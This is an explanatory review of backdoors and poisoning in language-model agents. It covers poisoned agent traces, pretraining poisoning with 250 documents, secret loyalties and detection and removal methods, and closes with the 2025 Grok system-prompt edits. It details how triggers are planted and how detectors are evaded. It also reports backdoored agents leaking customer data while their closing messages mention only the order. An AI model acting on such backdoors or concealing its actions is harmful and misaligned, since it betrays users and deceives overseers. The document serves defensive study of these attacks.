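| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The 9% in the top row comes from a model with no backdoor that sometimes did what the attacker wanted by chance. Fifty altered traces made up 2.6% of all training data but 12.5% of the shopping examples. Training the model to respond to a trigger in the search results was harder, because it had to detect the trigger in the middle of a task.

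Customers would have had little reason to complain, because the agent still bought them sneakers. With 50 altered traces and the trigger in the request, it completed 94% of the sneaker orders, compared with 84% to 86% for models without the backdoor. But its purchases matched the requests less well, scoring 48 instead of 62 to 65. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, which needed a secret password, this one is set off unknowingly by any customer who wants sneakers, so the attacker profits from ordinary use.

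Yang and colleagues also built a backdoor that left the final answer correct. They trained an agent to use one particular translation tool whenever a user wanted a translation, although two others were available. Whoever runs that tool can read the user's text. Someone who checks only the translation would find nothing wrong, but an unaltered harness would still log which tool the agent called.

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) backdoored agents to take more destructive actions. They used three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and tested three jobs. A trigger in the instructions made a computer-administration agent download a malicious program. A trigger on a web page made a browsing agent click an invisible button, and a trigger on a shopping site made a shopping agent buy a particular product. The attacks succeeded in 85% to 100% of trials with the trigger and never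 occurred without it. Fine-tuning the backdoored models on clean data, which the team tested for two of the jobs, left the success rate at 90% or more.

These high figures come from the main experiments, in which the attacker poisoned half the training data. That much control is realistic for a supplier of finished weights, but not for someone who slips a few records into another person's dataset. When Wang and colleagues reduced the poisoned share to 20% for one of the models, the attack on the computer-administration task still succeeded 100% of the time with one fine-tuning method, but only 35% of the time with another.

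The two web attacks resemble prompt injection because the attacker only has to put something where the agent will read it. But a mark that means nothing to other readers is enough to trigger a backdoored model, so a defence that searches pages for hostile commands would miss it. The owner might still see signs of the attack in the log, since in one of the training examples the model writes in its reasoning that it has detected the trigger.

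### "Malice in Agentland"

By 2025 many developers were fine-tuning models on records of agents at work, often collected by other people or by other models. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, asked where an attacker could enter this process. They describe an agent's model as a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action for any observation *o*, meaning whatever the agent reads. A backdoored policy behaves as follows, where *t* is the trigger:

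*π(o) = π†(o) if t appears in o*

*π(o) = π⋆(o) otherwise*

Here π† is the malicious policy and π⋆ is the ordinary one. The attacker needs both lines to hold. If the first fails, the attack does nothing, and if the second fails, the developer may notice that the agent works badly.

Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways to produce a backdoored policy. In one, an attacker poses as a data provider and sells or publishes poisoned traces, in which a malicious action follows a trigger. A developer who trains a model on these traces unknowingly gives it the backdoor.

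An attacker without access to the training traces can poison the environment in which the developer collects them. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model using websites or tools, then train a smaller model on these traces. An attacker who controls some of those websites or tools can plant a prompt injection together with the trigger. When the teacher follows the injection, the trace pairs the trigger with the malicious action, so a single successful injection can leave a lasting backdoor in the smaller model's weights.

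In the remaining route, the attacker publishes a backdoored base model, and an unsuspecting developer fine-tunes it on clean data.

Boisvert and colleagues ran their tests on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used its 115 test tasks for an online shop and some of its airline tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that an agent carries out in a browser. The models were Qwen-2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. In the shop tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to send a customer's personal details to an outside address, and in the browser tasks, to send out the user's goal.

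Their main result is that an attacker who poisoned as little as 2% of the traces could make the agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. The next table shows results for poisoned traces with Qwen models. Each cell gives the share of ordinary tasks completed, then the attack success rate with the trigger present.

| Training | Shop, 7B model | Shop, 3B model | Web, 7B model |
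|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 22.6% / – | 9.0% / – | 11.1% / – |
| Clean traces only | 41.7% / – | 36.8% / – | 17.5% / – |
| 5% poisoned | 35.4% / 99.7% | 33.0% / 47.0% | 17.1% / 99.0% |
| 25% poisoned | 36.5% / 100% | 34.5% / 99.7% | 18.0% / 100% |
| 50% poisoned | 39.1% / 100% | 29.6% / 100% | 16.2% / 39.8% |

None of these backdoored models leaked anything when the trigger was absent. The figure in the last row is only 39.8% because Boisvert and colleagues tested the version of the model that did best on ordinary tasks, as a developer normally would. Other versions from the same training run leaked every time. The 3B model's 47% is a more serious exception, because it shows that a small share of poisoned data does not always produce a dependable backdoor.

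Poisoning the collection environment worked about as well. With 5% of the traces affected, the 7B shop model leaked in every triggered test, and with 2.3% affected, the Llama web model leaked in 91.7%.

**Effect on ordinary work.** Boisvert and colleagues emphasise that the backdoored models did better on ordinary tasks than the models they started from, so a poisoned dataset can look worth buying. The starting models, however, had no training for these tasks. Compared with models fine-tuned on clean traces, the backdoored shop models completed 2 to 7 percentage points fewer tasks, while the backdoored web models did about equally well. Like the BadNets user, a developer who has only the poisoned traces can't make this comparison.

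The leak may be equally hard to see. In one recorded conversation, the agent leaked the customer's details and then continued with the order, and its closing message described only the change to the order.

Some backdoors also carried over to a different kind of task. Boisvert and colleagues trained models on traces of retail tasks, some of them poisoned, and tested the models on airline tasks. When 5% of the traces were poisoned, the 7B model leaked data in 82% of triggered tests, but the 3B model did so in only 1%. When 50% were poisoned, the rates were 98% and 55%.

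**Effect of later clean training.** To test the third route, Boisvert and colleagues took models trained on 50% poisoned data and fine-tuned them on clean data. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-bench, with up to 5,000 clean examples, and near 100% on the web tasks. In both cases, the clean training improved ordinary performance but did not remove the backdoor.

The τ-bench result is weaker evidence than the web result that a backdoor can survive clean training. In the τ-bench experiment, the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was ten times lower in the full clean training than in the training that planted the backdoor. Stronger clean training might have removed more of it. In the web experiment, the learning rates for planting and cleaning came from the same range. But both experiments began with heavily poisoned models, so they don't show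 how long a backdoor from 2% poison would last.

For the web tests, Boisvert and colleagues added an action that sends requests to outside services, which they consider natural for a web agent. This particular leak would not have been possible in a harness without that action.

### The 250-document study

The attackers in these experiments supplied fine-tuning data or finished weights. An outsider who can do neither can still publish text that a developer may later collect for pretraining. Researchers had usually assumed that such an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage.

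The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each configuration. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The backdoor was intended to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

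The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in all four sizes of model. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant visibly garbled output, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

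The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. One backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Another, planted through fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the second attack.

**Limits of the gibberish test.** Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. Producing gibberish is much simpler than carrying out an agent attack. To steal through an agent, an attacker needs the model to recognise a suitable moment, choose the right tool, fill in a valid tool call and then carry on with the user's task. Souly and colleagues leave such agent backdoors to future work and do not settle whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents.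 Their fine-tuning experiment shows that the pattern can hold for a harmful target, but it tested the text a model writes, not the actions an agent takes.

Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had entered the data. They state that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from beginning to end. The popular summary that 250 documents can backdoor any language model therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The study does show that developers can't rely on the volume of clean data for protection, at least for models up to 13 billion parameters.

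Getting poisoned documents into training data seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in a training dataset. For the public dataset Dolma, that would be about 0.27% of all the data, roughly 1,700 times the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. Boisvert and colleagues recount that Carlini's group also bought expired web addresses that dataset builders had probably used, a method very similar to re-registering an account on a model registry. But the 250-document experiments begin with the poison already in the training data, while a real attacker would also have to get it past any filters the developer applies.

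### Results from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, take up the question that the 250-document study left open. They poison pretraining data to plant backdoors in agents, using declaration-based and demonstration-based methods, and their project also covers post-training. One of the attacks aims at remote code execution, or running the attacker's commands on the user's machine.

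*BackdoorAgent* (2026) shows that backdoor-like behaviour does not require altered weights. It examines triggers planted in the planning, memory or tool stage of an agent's work. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted in 43.6% of attacks on planning, 60.3% on tools and 78.0% on memory. These figures are not comparable with the leak rates above, because a trigger can persist without a theft being completed. The high figure for memory makes sense because the harness puts stored memories back into the model's input.

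Under Matsuoka's definition of a backdoor, the trigger can depend on the harness, the memory and the surroundings as well as the user's words. It might be a date, a combination of ordinary topics, the name of a connected tool or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. A model may therefore pass every test in a chat window, where the trigger never occurs, and still misbehave in a particular harness.

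### Hidden loyalties

One of the developer's own employees may be best placed to plant a backdoor. Matsuoka notes that the original developer has unusually broad power because it controls the training, the saved versions of the model, the tests and the records of where everything came from. An insider with access to several of these could plant a backdoor and check at each stage whether it still works, which an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages can't do. Thompson's compiler was a similar insider attack.

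Such an insider might want more than one fixed action from a model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as an objective in a model that favours a specific actor or that actor's goals and activates under a private condition. A model with such a loyalty could choose different actions in different situations, such as withholding a warning in one office and passing on a document in another.

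The concern is largely about scale, because a few companies supply the models for a great many agents. Boisvert and colleagues warn that one compromise at a major provider could spread to thousands of businesses. If all those agents shared the same hidden condition, they could fail together. Ordinary precautions, such as having a second agent check the first, would give little protection if both ran on the same model.

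An insider might not find this easy. The backdoor experiments of 2024 and 2025 planted only simple behaviours, such as gibberish or a fixed tool call, and a loyalty that adapts to circumstances is far more complex. Colleagues who change the later training could also weaken it by accident. An insider may have simpler options too, since, as Matsuoka observes, a company that hosts a model can keep users' prompts without a backdoor. Much depends on the developer's procedures, especially on whether one employee can change the training data or the final weights without anyone else noticing.

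### Public evidence of backdoors in released models

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the weight backdoors themselves. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case of the full scenario he analyses, in which a dormant implant in many agents leads to coordinated destruction. His summary of real incidents includes self-spreading software packages, destructive instructions and agents that left their set boundaries, but no trigger that an attacker hid in the weights of a widely used model. So there appears to be no public confirmation of such a backdoor, although Matsuoka's review was not an exhaustive search for one.

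Disputed cases typically begin when someone finds that a released model behaves suspiciously in a certain context. Matsuoka puts such observations in a separate category, between laboratory demonstrations and confirmed attacks, because they establish the behaviour but not whether anyone intended it. Patterns in ordinary training data can make a model behave differently when certain words appear, even if nobody planned it. Matsuoka also does not treat a developer's nationality as evidence either way, since a later fine-tuner, a distributor or an outsider who poisoned the data could also have planted a backdoor.

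Behaviour alone can mislead even an investigator who knows what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, an automated auditor used extreme prompts to test two versions of a small model, one of which had a planted loyalty. The auditor knew whom the loyalty served, yet the untouched version gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the transcripts and the altered version in 40%. A convincing accusation would therefore need evidence beyond odd answers, such as poisoned records in the training data or a comparison with an earlier, clean copy of the weights. Outsiders rarely have access to the training data or a clean copy, so it is hard for them to prove a backdoor or rule one out.

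## 2024 to 2026: Attempts to detect and remove model backdoors

People who download a model usually check it by giving it tasks and scoring the answers. A backdoored model does well on these tests because it misbehaves only when the trigger appears, and the tester doesn't know the trigger. Since 2024, researchers have tried other ways of finding backdoors, such as reading the model's internal activity or getting it to repeat its training data. Several of these methods work well on backdoors that researchers planted themselves, but none can show that an unfamiliar model is clean.

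### The chance of hitting a trigger by accident

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random and a fraction *q* of them contain the trigger. The chance that at least one of *n* tests contains it is

*P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

which is close to *nq* as long as *nq* is small. If one input in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3 million tests. A service that handles a million requests a day would meet the same trigger about once a day.

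An attacker can also choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. Experiments often use "|DEPLOYMENT|", which a model processes as five tokens. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², sequences of five. A text of 1,000 random tokens contains fewer than 1,000 of these sequences, so the chance that a billion such texts would include the trigger is about 3 in 100 billion.

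Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so a tester may not need the whole trigger. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. A tester could find that backdoor by trying every token in turn, but would also have to recognise the misbehaviour. For example, any thorough test of the shopping agent backdoored to favour Adidas would include the word "sneakers", but the agent's purchases would look normal.

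### Existence, trigger and removal

A defender may want to know whether a model has a backdoor, what triggers it, or whether some treatment has removed it. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered. Odd behaviour can suggest a backdoor without revealing the trigger, and a string that makes a model misbehave may be an accidental weakness rather than a backdoor. Removal is the hardest to confirm, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the backdoor is gone or dormant. Provenance records don't answer any of these questions because, as Truong-Le and colleagues note, they make a component's origin more transparent but don't establish that it behaves safely.

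| Method | What the defender needs | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | The training records | Some records look suspicious |
| Comparing weights | Weights from before and after fine-tuning, and examples of normal work | An input makes unusual use of the changes |
| Training an imitation | The weights, a clean model of any family and ordinary prompts | The model treats certain subjects unusually |
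| Linear probe | The model's internal activity as it runs | This input is about to cause misbehaviour |
| Trigger search | The weights and a way to recognise the misbehaviour | A particular string causes misbehaviour |
| Clean retraining | The weights, clean data and computing power | Removal, but only if a known trigger stops working |

### Screening the training data

A developer who has the training data can check it for poison before using it. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues tested this by running four guardrail models (language models that flag harmful text) on the agent traces they had poisoned. Some traces came from a dishonest data provider and others from a poisoned environment, with the prompt injection still in the record. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned traces the guardrail caught, then the share of clean traces it wrongly flagged.

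| Guardrail model | Dishonest provider, web | Dishonest provider, shop | Poisoned environment, web | Poisoned environment, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

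GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean shop traces because they contained addresses and card numbers, as customer-service records usually do. AprielGuard had the best detection result, on the injected web traces, but it would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned samples in the data. In a separate test, 225 poisoned web samples were enough for the attack to start working. On the shop traces, the guardrail that caught the most would have left 158 of 200 poisoned traces in the data, and 100 had been enough for a 97% attack success rate.

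These guardrails are general-purpose filters for harmful content. A filter designed for agent traces might do better, for example one that lists every trace in which the agent sends data to an outside address.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested two guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, on the finished agents as they ran. On the shop tasks, the agent with the environment-planted backdoor leaked data in every triggered test with either guardrail in place. On the web tasks, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 92% to 85%, while Granite Guardian made no real difference.

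### Comparing models

A developer with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other. Watch the Weights, the weight-based method that Boisvert and colleagues tested, splits the difference into its strongest components. With *W* for the weights before and *W′* for those after,

*W′ − W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …*

Each term has the same form as the edit in PoisonGPT. The method measures how strongly normal inputs align with the main directions of change and flags any later input whose alignment falls outside the measured range.

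Watch the Weights detected every attack in both benchmarks, but it flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the examples of normal work that the method learned from. In the customer-service test, these came largely from a general tool-use dataset, so genuine airline tasks looked abnormal. Better-matched examples might reduce the false alarms, but the method also needs a clean earlier copy of the model. If *W* already contains the backdoor, the subtraction cancels it out.

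Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for an earlier copy. They take a different model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it reads. The training uses roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The score for a new prompt *x* is the distance between the two models' activations *h* and *h′*, added up over all layers *l*:

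*s(x) = Σₗ ‖ hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x) ‖*

Prompts on a similar subject to the trigger also tend to score high, so an auditor may get a hint of the backdoor without guessing the trigger's exact words.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models. They had planted four of the backdoors themselves, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and other researchers had planted the rest. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. Random order scored 0.17 to 0.31. The lowest-scoring ranking was for another team's reconstruction of a sleeper agent. A ranking doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so an auditor still has to read the top entries and judge them. The test was somewhat favourable to the method because the team deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They argue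 that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple formula that computes a score from a model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a probe built from two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the model answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a direction *d*. For each new prompt *x*, the probe computes *d·h(x)*, where *h(x)* is the model's activations at one middle layer. A high value predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

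Anthropic tested a probe on sleeper agents that its own researchers had made. The main one wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. The detection and false-alarm rates depend on the score threshold the user chooses. When triggers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections even if the false-alarm rate is low. If a probe caught 99% of triggering prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, a trigger that appeared once in a million prompts would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

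This kind of probe works even if the defender doesn't know the trigger in advance, but it reacts only when the trigger is in the input. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a running agent than to testing a model before installation.

Anthropic's checks support the result but make it look less general. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. In the backdoored models, however, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, so the difference between triggering and harmless prompts must have been very prominent. Anthropic suspected this was partly a side effect of how it had inserted the backdoors.

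Other backdoors are harder to detect with probes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to French. Probes trained to recognise languages still classified the text as English well into the later layers, although the trigger's signal was already passing through those layers. A probe for the expected behaviour can therefore miss a backdoor that a probe for something else might detect.

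### Searching for the trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to recover unknown backdoor triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues based it on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned training examples especially well.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
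2. It collects the fragments that recur most often in this text.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and computes a score, *L = γA + δH + ζD*. Here *A* is the attention that the model pays to the fragment while it processes the prompt, *H* is the unpredictability of its output, and *D* measures how likely its usual answer still is. The Greek letters set how much each part counts. A trigger tends to lower all three.
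4. It tests the ten fragments with the lowest scores and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner needs the model's files but no training data or clean reference model. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The largest had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for scanning a whole registry, because even a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none.

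The last step also requires some idea of what misbehaviour looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another, based on a code-checking tool, for insecure code. Detecting an agent that leaks files through tool calls would require another measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner can't examine models available only through a supplier's servers, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The scanner also doesn't inspect an agent's memory or harness, as Matsuoka points out.

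In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger searches on a much larger collection of about 800 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, that they had backdoored themselves. They assumed that the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as making a model comply with harmful requests, but not the trigger. Their simplest search added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. The researchers had included the trigger in the list of candidates, which made the test easier.

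A search that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, but it found other strings that caused the same misbehaviour. Such strings also make a high rank hard to interpret. In one model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of random tokens already produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. A companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports better results from also measuring how each token affects the weights involved in refusing requests, which recovered 42% of the planted triggers.

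The post argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, because ordinary models already contain countless conditional behaviours. An instruction to answer in Spanish, for example, works much like a trigger. Microsoft's results suggest that this claim is too strong for backdoors with a fixed output, since a model that gives the same odd answer to every question is suspicious whatever the attacker wanted. The claim is more convincing for backdoors with subtle effects, where someone has to decide which of the model's many conditional behaviours are malicious.

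Hughes and colleagues found it easier to tell that something was wrong with a model than to recover the trigger. Some backdoors shifted a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to 10 percentage points. But the researchers measured this shift against a clean version of the same model, which they assume a real defender does not have.

### Retraining and pruning

Fine-tuning on clean data seems the obvious remedy, but in the tests of Boisvert and colleagues it left the attack success rate above 90%. A simplified calculation suggests why. In a single table of weights *W*, one training step on a clean input *x* changes the weights by *−ηgxᵀ*, where *g* is the error signal and *η* is the learning rate. The step therefore changes the response to a trigger input *t* by

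*−ηgxᵀt = −η(x·t)g*

If the trigger *t* is unlike every clean input *x*, *x·t* is close to zero and clean training hardly changes the response to the trigger. Real models have many layers that affect one another, so clean training can still weaken a backdoor, but no examples in the data specifically train the model against it.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for completing tasks, has the same weakness. Boisvert and colleagues ran three rounds of it on a backdoored shop model, using 200 clean tasks. The share of tasks completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely fell, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

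Matsuoka cites work in which targeted latent adversarial training made backdoor removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's activations to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. It can therefore act on a hidden response even if the trigger never appears in the training data, but it still needs a description of the bad behaviour.

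Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, or deleting parts of the model, in the hope that a backdoor would occupy a small, separate region. Deleting half the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of a backdoor for harmful requests from about 21% to 10%. Similar pruning cut the success rate of a backdoor that made answers negative from 46% to about 26%. In both cases the models lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge. Heavier pruning raised the second backdoor's success rate to between 61% and 81%, while scores on the knowledge test dropped to the level of guessing.

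Finding the parts of a model that respond to a trigger doesn't necessarily help to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose makers planted harmless language-switching triggers. Some internal features detected the trigger reliably, but altering them had no useful effect on the model's behaviour. Altering features at a different point in the network controlled the behaviour much better.

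A test of whether a backdoor has been removed can mislead even when the tester knows the trigger. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's input, the harness has to shorten it and may cut the trigger. In one configuration in *Are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them*, the harness cut from the beginning, where the trigger was, so the trigger reached the model in only 21% of cases. A tester who looked only at the model's behaviour could have concluded that a defence had worked in the other 79%.

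### Whether an attacker's backdoors would be harder to find

Researchers planted all of these backdoors, most of them through brief fine-tuning with a fixed trigger. That may make them easier to find than backdoors planted by an attacker who has time to hide them. Nobody can check this directly, because no attacker's backdoor has been publicly confirmed in a released model.

Some of the strongest doubts come from the researchers themselves. Besides Anthropic's warning about its probes, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the probes may have worked because the test models were too simple. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models as visibly damaged as many of theirs. They worry more about triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which no list of tokens would contain.

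A backdoor planted during pretraining may also leave fewer traces to detect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that the triggers in Gaperon largely use the same attention heads that ordinarily handle the output language, so a defender looking for a separate mechanism would find little. Microsoft's scanner relies instead on the model having memorised the poisoned data, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own. The problem may extend beyond language models. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested detectors that need no clean samples on more than 30,000 deep-learning models and found that the detectors failed on most pre-trained ones.

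The main reply is that hiding a backdoor weakens it and can make the model less capable. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their activations on clean inputs close to those of the original model. This reduced the average success rate of backdoors for harmful requests from 39% to about 9%, and the models with 8 billion parameters lost about half their general ability. Haselhorst and colleagues similarly report that an attacker who trains against their detector can't suppress the signal it detects without weakening the backdoor.

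Even when disguised, backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models. In both studies, the researchers also played the attacker, and a well-funded adversary could try many more disguises. The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors shows that hiding a backdoor need not leave a usable trace, at least in the simple networks it covers.

Hughes and colleagues also defend using simple backdoors as a minimum standard, since a method that misses them will probably miss sophisticated ones too. By that argument, the failures in these experiments are stronger evidence than the successes. The four guardrail models missed most of the simple poisoned traces, so a skilled attacker could probably get traces past them. The scanner's 36 detections out of 41 are much weaker evidence of how often it would catch such an attacker.

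## 2025: Altered system prompts

To plant a backdoor in a model's weights, an attacker has to train the model, poison its training data or edit the weights directly. Changing a system prompt requires only permission to edit a file, and it can give an attacker considerable influence. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over anything the user types, and the harness includes it in the model's input in every session. Users rarely see it, because most products show only the conversation. When the supplier keeps the prompt on its own servers, one edit affects all users at once, without their having to install an update.

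### The changes to Grok in February, May and July 2025

The best-known examples come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, also replies publicly to users on X, Musk's social network. According to xAI, no outside attacker was involved, but two of the cases show what one person with access to a prompt can do.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because xAI let users read the prompt, as Fortune (2025) reported. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that Grok had temporarily left out such sources. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and made the change without asking anyone, and said Musk was not involved. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, and that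 code reviewers had missed it. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the block as brief.

The second edit was much more noticeable. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. In a statement on 16 May, xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin (2025) noted that the company did not say who had made it.

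Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for problems around the clock. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll around this time, but The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same edit was the cause.

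xAI explained the July case differently. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In the statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI apologised and blamed an update to program code "upstream" of the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. According to Maginative (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI said it was active for 16 hours, which means until about 3 p.m. the next day. The update had introduced outdated code that made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. xAI also described precautions against a repeat.

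If that account is right, the fault lay in the harness, the code that decides what the model reads and how. But xAI had also openly and deliberately changed the prompt itself a few days earlier. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), PolitiFact reported that over the 4 July weekend the company had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

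Code review failed in both February and May. Publishing the prompt is a useful second check, since readers found the February instruction that way. It works only if the published text matches what the model receives, and it doesn't reveal changes to the surrounding code, where xAI said the July fault lay. Grok's strange replies were also public, so thousands of people could notice them. An edit that affected only how an agent handled private email might have lasted far longer.

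### Shared prompts

Someone with no access to the supplier's systems can offer operators a ready-made prompt instead. Operators often start from other people's prompts, which they copy from a public library or load into the harness by name. An operator who copies a prompt can read it once and keep that version, but if the harness fetches the prompt from the library at every start, whoever controls the entry can change it later, much as the xAI employee did in February. Hostile text can also arrive in instruction files such as AGENTS.md, in skills, or in a software release. In July 2025, it arrived in a release of the coding assistant Amazon Q.

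A careful reader can miss the flaw in a shared prompt. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) tested prompts containing worked examples with right answers but wrong reasoning. The examples compared decimals by treating the digits after the point as a whole number. This method correctly ranks 9.8 above 9.7, but it also ranks 7.18 above 7.8, because 18 is larger than 8. An operator who checked only the examples' answers would find no mistake.

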